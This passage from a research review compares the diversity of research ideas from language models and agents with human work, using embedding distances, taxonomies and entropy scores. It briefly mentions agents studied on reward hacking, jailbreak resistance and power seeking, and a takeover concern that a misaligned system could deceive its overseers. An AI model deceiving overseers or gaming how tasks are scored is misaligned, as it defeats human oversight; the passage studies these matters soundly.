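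The result for average distance between ideas is more reliable. Shared sources could have made the AI ideas more alike, since each set of five papers went to every framework and every open model and so produced up to 20 ideas. But an area had 20 such sets per year, or 400 ideas, and only 4.8% of the pairs among 400 ideas come from the same set. Even if all 20 ideas from a set were identical and all other pairs were as far apart as human papers, the average would fall only from the human papers' 0.599 to 0.570. The AI ideas averaged 0.554, so sharing a set can't account for the whole difference. The sets may still have covered only part of each area, and the average distance between the starting papers would be a useful baseline.

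Tang and Yang found the same concentration using distance to the centroid, but that score adds almost no information beyond the average distance between pairs.

The study also compares AI-generated ideas with finished papers, which is a harder problem. By the time a paper appears, its authors have chosen the idea over others, changed the method when something failed, and satisfied reviewers. Each step can add specific details that make papers easier to tell apart, and extracting the question and method from both kinds of text doesn't undo this. Publication may also remove some of the strangest human ideas, which would make the papers less varied. Comparing AI-generated ideas with human ideas that haven't been carried out yet, such as those in grant proposals, would avoid most of these differences.

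The keyword measure also favours the follow-on papers because their authors wrote later and could see which topics were becoming popular, while the agents could search only papers available at the time of the starting set. The models may have picked up some later topics in training, which would help the AI ideas. The list contains the most frequent tenth of keywords in each field, so a high score means agreement with the following year's mainstream, and an agent would get no credit for finding a promising subject that nobody else took up.

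The citation score is weaker still. Tang and Yang tested it on 16,500 human papers by predicting each paper's citations from its 20 nearest neighbours. The correlation with actual citations was 0.166, so the prediction accounted for less than 3% of the variation. The main comparison also compares predicted citations for AI ideas with actual citations for human papers. Using the neighbours' average for both groups would be fairer. As a measure of value, the score also penalises an idea in a neglected region if the few papers there went uncited, whatever the reason.

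### Small models and the mathematics exception

Four of the five models are small by current standards, and GPT-5.4 accounts for only about 1% of the runs. Its results don't suggest that a stronger model would close all the gaps. GPT-5.4's ideas were on average 0.303 from the centre of their area, closer than those of any open model (0.319 to 0.340) and much closer than human papers (0.362). But its citation score was about the same as that of human papers (0.472 against 0.464). GPT-5.4 seems to have concentrated on a narrow range of well-cited subjects, although one year's sample is too little to tell whether that is typical of large models.

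Other studies give mixed evidence about newer models. In Bao and colleagues' study, reasoning models did not differ significantly from human authors in spread, but this was spread across different papers, not within one area. For product ideas, the reasoning model o3-mini was the least diverse of all the models because it kept proposing desk organizers, while DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, was among the most diverse. A figure such as 28.5% therefore applies to a particular mixture of models and prompts, and it would be unwise to treat it as a general limit on AI systems.

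The gaps also varied by field. AI ideas trailed human papers on keywords by 14.1 percentage points in medicine but only 3.9 in economics. Mathematics was the only field where AI ideas were no more concentrated than human papers, and its citation scores were also level. But coverage was still lower in mathematics. AI ideas there stayed significantly closer to their starting papers than follow-on work did, and they trailed by 10.1 points on keywords, a larger gap than in the average field.

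### When agents carry out the research

The experiment with 936 agents in 35 laboratories avoids comparing ideas with finished papers, since the agents ran their experiments and wrote up the results. People set the budgets and research topics, so the agents did not entirely choose the subjects they covered. The evidence concerns what they contributed within those subjects.

Maier reports that two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The judges may not be reliable enough to measure such a small novelty gap. In a separate test in the same project, all 21 setups that judged papers from the text alone failed a basic check that used scrambled words.

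A second comparison found a much larger difference. Continual learning, which means training a model on new material without making it forget the old, was the agents' most popular subject. The project compared their 125 main studies on it with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026:

| Share of studies | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
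| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves. The comparison favors the human papers, because conferences select partly for novelty and nobody filtered the agents' studies that way. If the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and half of the rejected papers also introduced something new, the human rate would be 60% across all submissions, still three times the agents' rate. Incentives may explain more of the gap, because the agents' community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, and fewer than a quarter of its studies supported their main hypothesis.

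Neither comparison measures coverage in the nearest-neighbour sense. Topic embeddings would give a high score to a set of studies that touched every topic in the continual-learning literature, even if it introduced almost nothing. The project found one direct cause of narrowing in controlled trials, where agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

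### What people choose when they use AI

When researchers use AI, a person still decides which project to pursue, so any narrowing could come from the AI system's suggestions, the person's choices, or the kinds of problem that suit the tool.

Grant proposals show part of this process before any research has taken place. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2021 to 2025. It covers every award the agencies made public, along with confidential proposals from two universities, including unfunded ones. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) gives the totals as 131,000 awards and 5,700 proposals.

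Qian and colleagues compared each abstract's vocabulary with that of human abstracts from 2021 and of versions rewritten by GPT-3.5 to estimate how much of the abstract a language model had written or edited. From 2023 on, abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI-modified sentences and one with around 10% to 15%. The researchers then ranked the abstracts by their average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year.

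More AI use went with less distinctive projects. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use corresponded to a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The calculation compares grants by the same investigator, so the drop isn't merely due to some scientists both using AI and preferring conventional topics.

The lower distinctiveness might instead reflect AI's writing style, so Qian and colleagues measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after a language model rewrote them. The averages were nearly identical, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more conventional. But investigators may have used AI for their safer or rushed proposals, and Qian and colleagues state that their results are not causal. The percentiles also don't show how large the change was. The study used SPECTER2, which produced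 similarities within a narrow range in *HindSight*, so a small difference in distance could move an abstract several places in the ranking.

This calculation compares each new proposal with previously funded work, so it measures novelty. To find subjects that are losing attention, one would instead look for the new proposal closest to each previously funded project. Projects in an abandoned subject would then have no close match. The present calculation misses such a subject because it has no new proposals to count.

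The selection process at the NIH may add to the narrowing. The same increase in AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher, and funded projects produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited papers. Neither pattern appeared at the NSF. Scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, so AI suggestions and human judgement may both favour familiar work.

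In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Most of that period came before language models could propose research ideas. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks for analysing images. In these papers, people had usually chosen the question and used AI as a tool to study it.

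The study sampled batches of papers and measured the "diameter" of the space that their embeddings covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in over 70% of the more than 200 subfields. Papers that used AI were also spread less evenly across topics.

Some of this difference may come from how the groups were formed. Papers that use the same kind of tool share vocabulary and cite the same methods papers, and the embedding model was trained partly on citations. Papers that used electron microscopes might therefore also have a smaller diameter than the rest of their field. Comparing AI with other widely used tools would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI. The figure compares two groups of papers, and those using AI were only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole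 has narrowed by that amount.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists applied AI more to topics with more available data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use. Scientists also had personal reasons to choose topics with plenty of data, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. An AI system that proposed ideas evenly across a field would not change these incentives, so its ideas for topics with little data might still go unused.

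## What does sorting ideas into a taxonomy show?

Embedding distances mix an idea's subject with its approach, so ideas about many subjects can score as diverse even if they all take the same approach. Sorting ideas into a taxonomy (a fixed list of categories) avoids this problem if the categories describe only the approach. The results are also easier to interpret than a distance because they show which kinds of idea are common and which are rare.

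### From labels to a score

Researchers first write a list of categories. People or a language model then label each idea, and the researchers check that labellers agree. The researchers then compare the share of ideas in each category with an even spread or with the shares in human work.

Entropy measures how close the shares are to an even spread. For the comparison with human work, a simple measure is total variation distance (TVD), the share of ideas that would have to change category for the two distributions to match:

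TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the AI and human shares of category i. Suppose people and two AI systems propose remedies for sycophancy of the four kinds described earlier:

| Source | Training examples | Training objective | Internal activations | Prompts | Entropy | TVD from human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.85 bits | 0 |
| System 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 1.16 bits | 0.30 |
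| System 2 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.16 bits | 0.60 |

The two systems have the same entropy, but System 2 is twice as far from the human distribution because it concentrates on the remedy that people propose least. This distance isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who already has plenty of human ideas might learn more from System 2.

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

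κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each put 60% of ideas in one category and 40% in another. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of ideas. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.75. A high kappa means other labellers would probably assign the same labels, but the categories could still be the wrong ones for the purpose.

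### Seven kinds of gap and seven kinds of method

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* gives each idea two labels. The "opportunity pattern" is the kind of gap that motivates the work:

- a puzzle or contradiction
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence or measurements
- separate lines of work that someone could bridge
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of resources such as data or computing power

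The "method paradigm" is the kind of contribution the idea makes:

- synthesis of separate lines of work
- extension to broader conditions
- greater robustness
- formal derivation
- empirical mapping, such as a benchmark or comparison
- a tool, material or system
- optimization or search

The study drew its initial list of 11 opportunities and 9 methods from four US government agencies' guidance on research proposals and research gaps. The researchers tried these labels on 150 papers, merged overlapping labels and removed any that suited only one field.

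GPT-5.4-mini then labelled all the ideas. Two of the authors checked its labels on the same 150 papers, with an average kappa of 0.84 for opportunities and 0.81 for methods. These figures probably overstate how reliable the labels are, because the authors had already adjusted the categories to fit those papers and saw the model's label before judging whether it was acceptable. They also report no kappa for two people labelling independently.

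The human ideas came from 11,683 papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified around six earlier papers that most directly shaped its main idea. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea. A language model also summarised the published paper's own idea in the same format, as a motivation and a method.

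All nine models were more concentrated than the human papers on both sets of labels. The table shows six of them, with the study's entropies converted to effective numbers:

| Source | Effective opportunity patterns, out of 7 | TVD from human papers | Effective method paradigms, out of 7 | TVD from human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 6.1 | – | 6.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 0.348 | 5.5 | 0.227 |
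| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.351 | 5.5 | 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8 | 0.400 | 5.2 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 0.382 | 4.2 | 0.368 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.0 | 0.512 | 4.9 | 0.339 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9 | 0.521 | 4.2 | 0.391 |

The study also reports Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the nine models, it ranged from 0.128 to 0.259 for opportunities and from 0.070 to 0.190 for methods.

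Most of the difference between the human papers and the models' ideas came from ideas that connect existing work. A bridging opportunity was the starting point for 12.1% of human papers and for 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human papers and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. Qwen3-8B's excess of bridging ideas was 37.6 percentage points, which accounts for almost all of its TVD of 0.382. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's excess accounts for all of its TVD, so that model proposed no other kind of opportunity noticeably more often than people did.

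The gap was much larger in machine learning than in the natural sciences. Bridging opportunities made up 58.7% to 82.3% of the models' machine learning ideas, compared with 14.0% of people's. For *Nature Communications*, they made up 24.3% to 54.2% of the models' ideas and 10.2% of people's. A single figure for AI ideas therefore depends on the mix of fields in the sample.

A count of main verbs gave a similar result without the fourteen categories. GPT-5.4-mini first reduced each idea to one sentence with no field-specific detail. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the ideas from two models and 2.35% of the human ideas. The human ideas were about ten times as likely to have "replace" (9.13% against 0.92%) or "decouple" (2.33% against 0.21%) as the main verb.

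In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in an AI agent. They gave Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference papers and general research direction behind papers selected for talks at ICLR 2026. In a sample of 20, they judged that 17 of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the reference papers, while none of the matching human ideas did. When GPT-6 Astra labelled the agent's ideas for all 152 papers, the share was 78.4%. That analysis had no human comparison, so the evidence for a gap between the agent and humans comes only from the 20 pairs.

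### Does the task push models towards synthesis?

The main prompt in *Measuring the Gap* may have encouraged synthesis. It describes the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature" and asks for a motivation that should "synthesize the research gap". *Measuring the Gap* therefore repeated the experiment with more neutral verbs. The share of bridging opportunities fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so those words explain little of the gap.

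Both prompts still supplied a short list of papers and asked for one coherent idea based only on them, and combining the papers is a natural response to that request. Human authors had no such limit and chose which earlier work to build on. The summaries of the human papers may add to the gap, because the model that wrote them had to state how each idea departed from earlier work. This could make a human idea that combined two methods look like a more specific contribution. Even so, the human share of bridging opportunities would have to be about four times as high to match the models' share.

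More detailed reading didn't help. For 1,000 of the papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the full text of the earlier papers and wrote their own summaries to replace the abstracts. Bridging opportunities rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both models' methods moved farther from the human distribution.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect:

| Model | Bridging opportunities | Synthesis methods | Effective opportunity patterns |
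|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 38.7% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking mode | 71.1% | 52.2% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 22.5% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking mode | 59.1% | 30.7% | 3.3 |

Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models' hypotheses were more widely spread than those of other models. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model could propose a connection every time but connect different concepts for each paper, which would spread its ideas out in embedding space. The thinking-mode test is a cleaner comparison because it changes one setting within the same model, but it covers only two models.

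Ideas that the models present as a synthesis may not draw evenly on their sources. The study embedded each idea and its earlier papers and measured how evenly the idea's similarity was spread over those papers, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Human ideas scored 0.72, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas 0.67 and Qwen3-8B's 0.65. This fits the earlier finding that one or two papers in a prompt usually influence the resulting idea most. The comparison somewhat favours the human ideas, because a model had picked the papers for their influence on those ideas.

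### Nine agents and eleven method families

Agents that work on a problem for days repeatedly choose new ideas, so the distribution of their ideas across categories can change. Wen and colleagues tracked this distribution in teams of nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

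PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days.

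In one team, each agent started with a different, loosely described research direction, while in the other, the agents chose their own. Both teams shared findings and code. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families: self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curriculum, model internals, evolutionary methods, and "other". At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of the families that the active agents were working on.

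Without assigned directions, the agents quickly concentrated on a few families of ideas, such as self-training. Assigning directions kept the team spread out across families, and the team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse in development runs. The pool was also skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

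This is weak evidence for the effect of assigned directions, because each condition had only one team. The study's confidence intervals come from resampling the nine agents within each team, so the intervals don't measure how much a second team's results would have differed. The agents also read one another's findings, so one early success could have influenced all nine.

### Finer categories can hide a concentration

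If nine agents split 5, 2, 1 and 1 over four families, the entropy is 1.66 bits, which corresponds to an effective number of 3.2 families. The maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, because nine agents can occupy at most nine of the eleven families on the list.

Random choice is a more realistic benchmark than the ceiling. If each agent independently picked one of the eleven families at random, some would pick the same family, and the entropy would average about 2.53 bits. The example team's entropy is well below that, so the team looks concentrated.

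Now suppose somebody divides the largest family into three narrower ones, and its five agents fall into groups of 2, 2 and 1. Entropy rises by the family's share times the entropy of the split inside it:

1.66 + 5/9 × 1.52 = 2.50 bits

The effective number of families rises from 3.2 to 5.7, although no agent has changed its idea. Random choice among the thirteen families would average 2.62 bits, so the team now looks almost as spread out as if it had chosen at random.

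Both lists may be valid, since the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Many methods also fit more than one family. One of the best in the study, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a "truth direction" in the strong model's internal activations, weights the training examples by confidence, refines the model with an evolutionary search and averages 16 trained copies. It could be classified under model internals, confidence weighting, evolutionary search or ensembling, and any single label would leave out the other three.

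Finer categories are less likely to undermine comparisons with human work, because splitting a category can raise TVD or leave it unchanged but never lower it. Half of Qwen3-8B's ideas started from a bridging opportunity, compared with an eighth of the human papers. At least 37.6% of the model's ideas would therefore have to change category to match the human distribution, however finely bridging was divided. Categories that cut across the present ones could still remove the gap.

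### Do different starting ideas keep agents apart?

In their August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues also measured the spread of their agents' methods. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of seven to ten method families for each kind of misbehaviour, based on a literature review. The researchers calculated entropy over a moving window of 41 methods and divided it by its maximum, so an even spread scores 1.

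The average stayed near 0.5, declining slightly. With eight families, 0.5 corresponds to an effective number of 2.8 families. Teams differed widely. Most settled on a single family partway through, while those working on hallucination, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) kept exploring to the end. The dominant family also depended on the problem. For power seeking, 95% of methods trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while for sycophancy nearly all trained it on its own non-sycophantic answers.

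The sycophancy result shows how much the taxonomy's level of detail matters. With 98% of methods in one family, the effective number is about 1.1. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of methods also steered the model's internal activations, usually to produce better answers for it to learn from. If that share held throughout the family, splitting the family by whether a method used steering would raise the effective number to about 1.9.

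The same study tested whether different starting points would keep a team's methods varied, this time with repeated runs. Teams of five agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Seven teams received no human ideas, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received five different ideas, one per agent. Claude sorted the methods into eight families, so the maximum entropy was 3 bits.

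Teams with five different ideas started out more varied than those with a shared idea, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, an effective number of 1.3 families. Five different ideas didn't improve the final score either, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead. In a broader test on seven kinds of misbehaviour, 30 runs that started from one human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

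This is better evidence than the single pair of teams in Wen and colleagues' study, but the two experiments used different tasks, models and kinds of assignment. Wen and colleagues assigned loose directions that an agent could follow in many ways. Chen and colleagues gave each agent one specific method to try first and allowed it to switch if something else clearly worked better. All five agents could see a shared leaderboard, so they had a good reason to switch to the leading method. Assigned directions may keep agents on different approaches only if the agents have to stick to them, which neither study tested.

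In both studies, Claude models proposed and sorted the ideas, and neither study describes a comparison with human labels. If Claude tends to overlook a distinction when it proposes methods, it may overlook the same distinction when it labels them.

### From methods to research agendas

To see whether automated researchers are neglecting whole parts of a field, we need a taxonomy of research agendas, because method families are too narrow. AI alignment has several such taxonomies.

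One of the most detailed taxonomies is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series from the research group Arb Research. It organises about 800 links, mostly to papers and blog posts, under roughly 70 agendas. "Debate", for example, covers attempts to get reliable answers from AI systems by having them argue against each other, and "sparse coding" covers attempts to break a model's internal activity into understandable parts. Human effort is spread unevenly across the agendas. The review lists 57 outputs for red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), 44 for sparse coding, six for debate and two for introspection training. It would therefore be odd to compare AI-generated work only with an even spread and not with these counts.

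The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may unite an agenda. A piece of work can belong to several agendas. The top-level categories also change. The 2024 edition divided the field into "control" and "understanding", while the 2025 edition separates "black-box" work, which studies a model's behaviour, from "white-box" work, which looks inside the model. An apparent shift in AI-generated work between the two years could therefore come from the new headings alone.

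Other lists divide the field differently. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the same agendas by the problem they might solve. It connects 24 of them to the difficulty of specifying human values but only six to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. A team of agents could cover many agendas on the first list while working on only one of these problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the stages of managing risk, with separate chapters on assessing risks and developing trustworthy systems. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, groups weak-to-strong generalization with debate under "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising work that people can't easily check, while the Shallow Review puts both under "Make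 AI solve it".

### What counts as alignment?

The lists also differ because researchers disagree about what alignment covers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings:

| Meaning | What researchers want to align | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour | It does what its developers intend |
| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its social setting | It doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends |
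| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | They don't pursue outcomes that threaten human control |

Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. Reducing false statements makes a system more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation. But someone worried about takeover might object if the same change made the system more competent without added safeguards, because a misaligned system could then deceive its overseers more effectively. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may help against both social harms and takeover without making systems much less reliable, but they have found no published argument that the aims generally support each other.

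The choice of meaning determines which categories a coverage score includes. The ten kinds of misbehaviour that Chen and colleagues studied include hallucination, social bias and power seeking, which correspond roughly to the three meanings. A taxonomy built only around takeover might have no category for social bias, so new remedies for it would not raise the score, no matter how many there were. If the taxonomy also had a branch for social harms, the first such remedy would raise the score.

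### Mapping AI-generated work onto agendas

Each agenda in the Shallow Review has a short description that could serve as a labelling rule. The entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) gives the agenda's aim, general approach and "theory of change", meaning how the work is supposed to make AI safer. Labellers could compare an AI-generated idea with these fields and choose a main agenda, plus any others that fit. A second labeller would label a sample of the same ideas, and kappa would measure how well the two agree. The researchers would then report the share of agendas reached and the TVD between the AI-generated ideas and the human outputs in the review.

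Four methods from the two Anthropic studies show how this might work:

| Method | Main agenda | Another agenda that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model to prefer answers that hold firm when a user objects | Iterative alignment at post-train-time | Synthetic data for alignment |
| Trains a model to correct false premises but accept true ones | Iterative alignment at post-train-time | Synthetic data for alignment |
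| Selects training examples whose weak labels fit the strong model's embeddings | Weak-to-strong generalization | Data quality for alignment |
| Finds a "truth direction" in a model's activations and uses it to weight examples | Weak-to-strong generalization | Extracting latent knowledge |

The four methods cover two of about 70 agendas (3%) when each method is counted only under its main agenda, and five (7%) when each is counted under every agenda it fits. A coverage figure therefore needs a stated rule for counting work that fits several agendas, and the same rule has to apply to the human work.

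The table also shows how much the assigned task can determine coverage. Chen and colleagues' agents had to submit a trained model, so most of their 1,601 methods would probably fall under "Iterative alignment at post-train-time", which covers changes to a model after its initial training. The low coverage would reflect the assignment more than the agents' preferences. Researchers would have to let agents choose among agendas to learn which ones they tend to neglect.

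No published study appears to have mapped AI-generated ideas onto a taxonomy of alignment agendas, although such a mapping would matter for plans to automate alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists tasks that are hard to supervise, including judging whether a body of research is broad enough. It also warns that agents' research will be more correlated than human research, because the agents share weights, training processes and data. Counting agents or papers would then overstate the number of separate approaches tried.

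The closest precedent is the Shallow Review's use of language models to sort human work. A model first assigned papers to agendas, but with "systematic omissions", so the team reclassified the papers by hand. Having AI revise the taxonomy to fit the papers worked poorly, as did automated clustering. After publication, a commenter reported that three outputs listed under one agenda had titles that matched no real papers or posts. Newer models may do better, but anyone mapping thousands of AI-generated ideas this way should first have people label a random sample, including some of the ideas the model leaves out.

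## Do the scores track real differences between ideas?

Most diversity scores in these studies are calculated from the similarity between texts. But two texts can be similar because they propose the same idea or because they answer the same question in the same format. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a null, which is the similarity they would expect without the effect they claim. A dispute over how much language models repeat each other shows how far the conclusion can depend on the choice of null.

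### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that such similar answers could make human thought more uniform over time.

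For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Nearly all of these pairs answer different requests, so they share no topic, vocabulary or format. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this range only gives a sense of the scale. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter null from the original study's data, using answers from 43 models to 50 of the requests. They measured how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. To identify the ideas, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and label each answer with one core idea. They also used clustering algorithms to group the answers to all 50 requests by their embeddings.

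| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request and same model, all ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

The bottom row comes from the original study, with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A similarity of 0.8 looks very unusual against the different-request null but is common against the stricter one. The lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about what one would expect from two different ideas under the stricter null.

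Some of the effect survives, since pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The table also gives a rough minimum for how often a model repeated an idea. Let s be the share of same-model pairs that express the same idea. Even if all of those pairs scored above 0.8, reaching 61% would require

s + (1 − s) × 0.20 = 0.61

so s is at least 0.51, or 0.43 with the clustering figure of 32%. This is only approximate, because the different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models. A single model's habits of phrasing could account for part of the excess.

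Neither study has a matched set of human answers, so nobody knows whether people would repeat themselves less than the models do. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and a group of people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from paid online participants, but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

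Another of the original measurements has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. The count would be one if the models were completely distinct, and about 22 if the 50 answers were drawn at random, but there is no figure for 25 writers who differ as much as people normally do.

### Counting research ideas with a fixed threshold

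Research ideas on one topic are like answers to one request, so a count of near-duplicates can mistake different ideas for copies. The error rates of 20% and 32% don't apply directly to research ideas, because they come from chatbot answers and a particular embedding model. But even a far lower rate can make a count unreliable if it compares each idea with every earlier one.

Suppose a model writes 4,000 ideas that are all different, and any two of them have a 0.5% chance of scoring above the threshold by accident. The 1,001st idea has to pass 1,000 comparisons, and its chance of passing them all is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If r is the false-match rate and the matches are independent, the expected number of ideas that survive is

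1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)³⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 1/r = 200

Si, Yang and Hashimoto used this kind of comparison and found about 200 non-duplicates among 4,000 ideas per topic. The curve in the invented example would level off as theirs did. If each idea were compared only with those already kept, about 600 would remain.

This calculation shows that a count of distinct ideas is hard to interpret without an estimate of the false-match rate. It doesn't show that Claude's 4,000 ideas were all different. False matches probably concentrate among ideas with generic wording, so more than 200 ideas would survive at the same average rate. Researchers could estimate the false-match rate by reading a random sample of the pairs above the threshold. If 2% of all pairs are above it and readers judge a quarter of those to be different ideas, the rate is about 0.5%.

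The right threshold also varies by topic. In the clustering version of the stricter null, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across the 50 requests and exceeded 0.8 for 11 of them. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would make a narrow topic look repetitive and could miss reworded copies in a broad one.

Adjusting the threshold for each topic would only partly help. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude's labels of which pairs share an idea to test how well similarity separates those pairs from the rest. For a typical request, a random same-idea pair was more similar than a random different-idea pair 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Any threshold will therefore merge many different ideas, miss many repeated ones, or do some of both.

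### Diversity scores can rise without a clear rise in ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, first with a plain prompt and then with five rewordings. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for surprising imagery. The table gives averages over the twelve topics, with all 15 models' answers pooled:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
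|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio (centred) | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Effective rank (centred) | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average distance (Rao's quadratic entropy) | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of ideas, from Claude's labels | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The participation ratio more than tripled, but the rise in the number of ideas was not statistically significant. The poet prompt produced answers about a quarter shorter than the plain prompt did, so longer answers can't explain the higher embedding scores.

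The models' most common idea did fall from 48% to 34% of the answers that Claude could classify. However, Claude counted an idea only if at least ten of the 100 sampled answers expressed it, so no topic could have more than ten ideas. The share of answers without a countable idea rose from 20% to around 40% with the poet prompt and another reworded prompt. Those answers could contain many rare new ideas or just unusual imagery. The labels can't distinguish the two, which is a serious limitation for anyone looking for neglected research directions.

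The scores also disagreed about which topics were diverse. Time was the least diverse of the twelve topics by the average distance between a model's answers, but the most diverse by participation ratio. Most metaphors for time were close to the river, but their small differences pointed in many directions, and centring the embeddings removes the part they share. Claude's labels agreed better with average distance, with time as the second least diverse topic. Across all twelve topics, the rank correlations between the labels and average distance were moderate, at 0.57 to 0.69.

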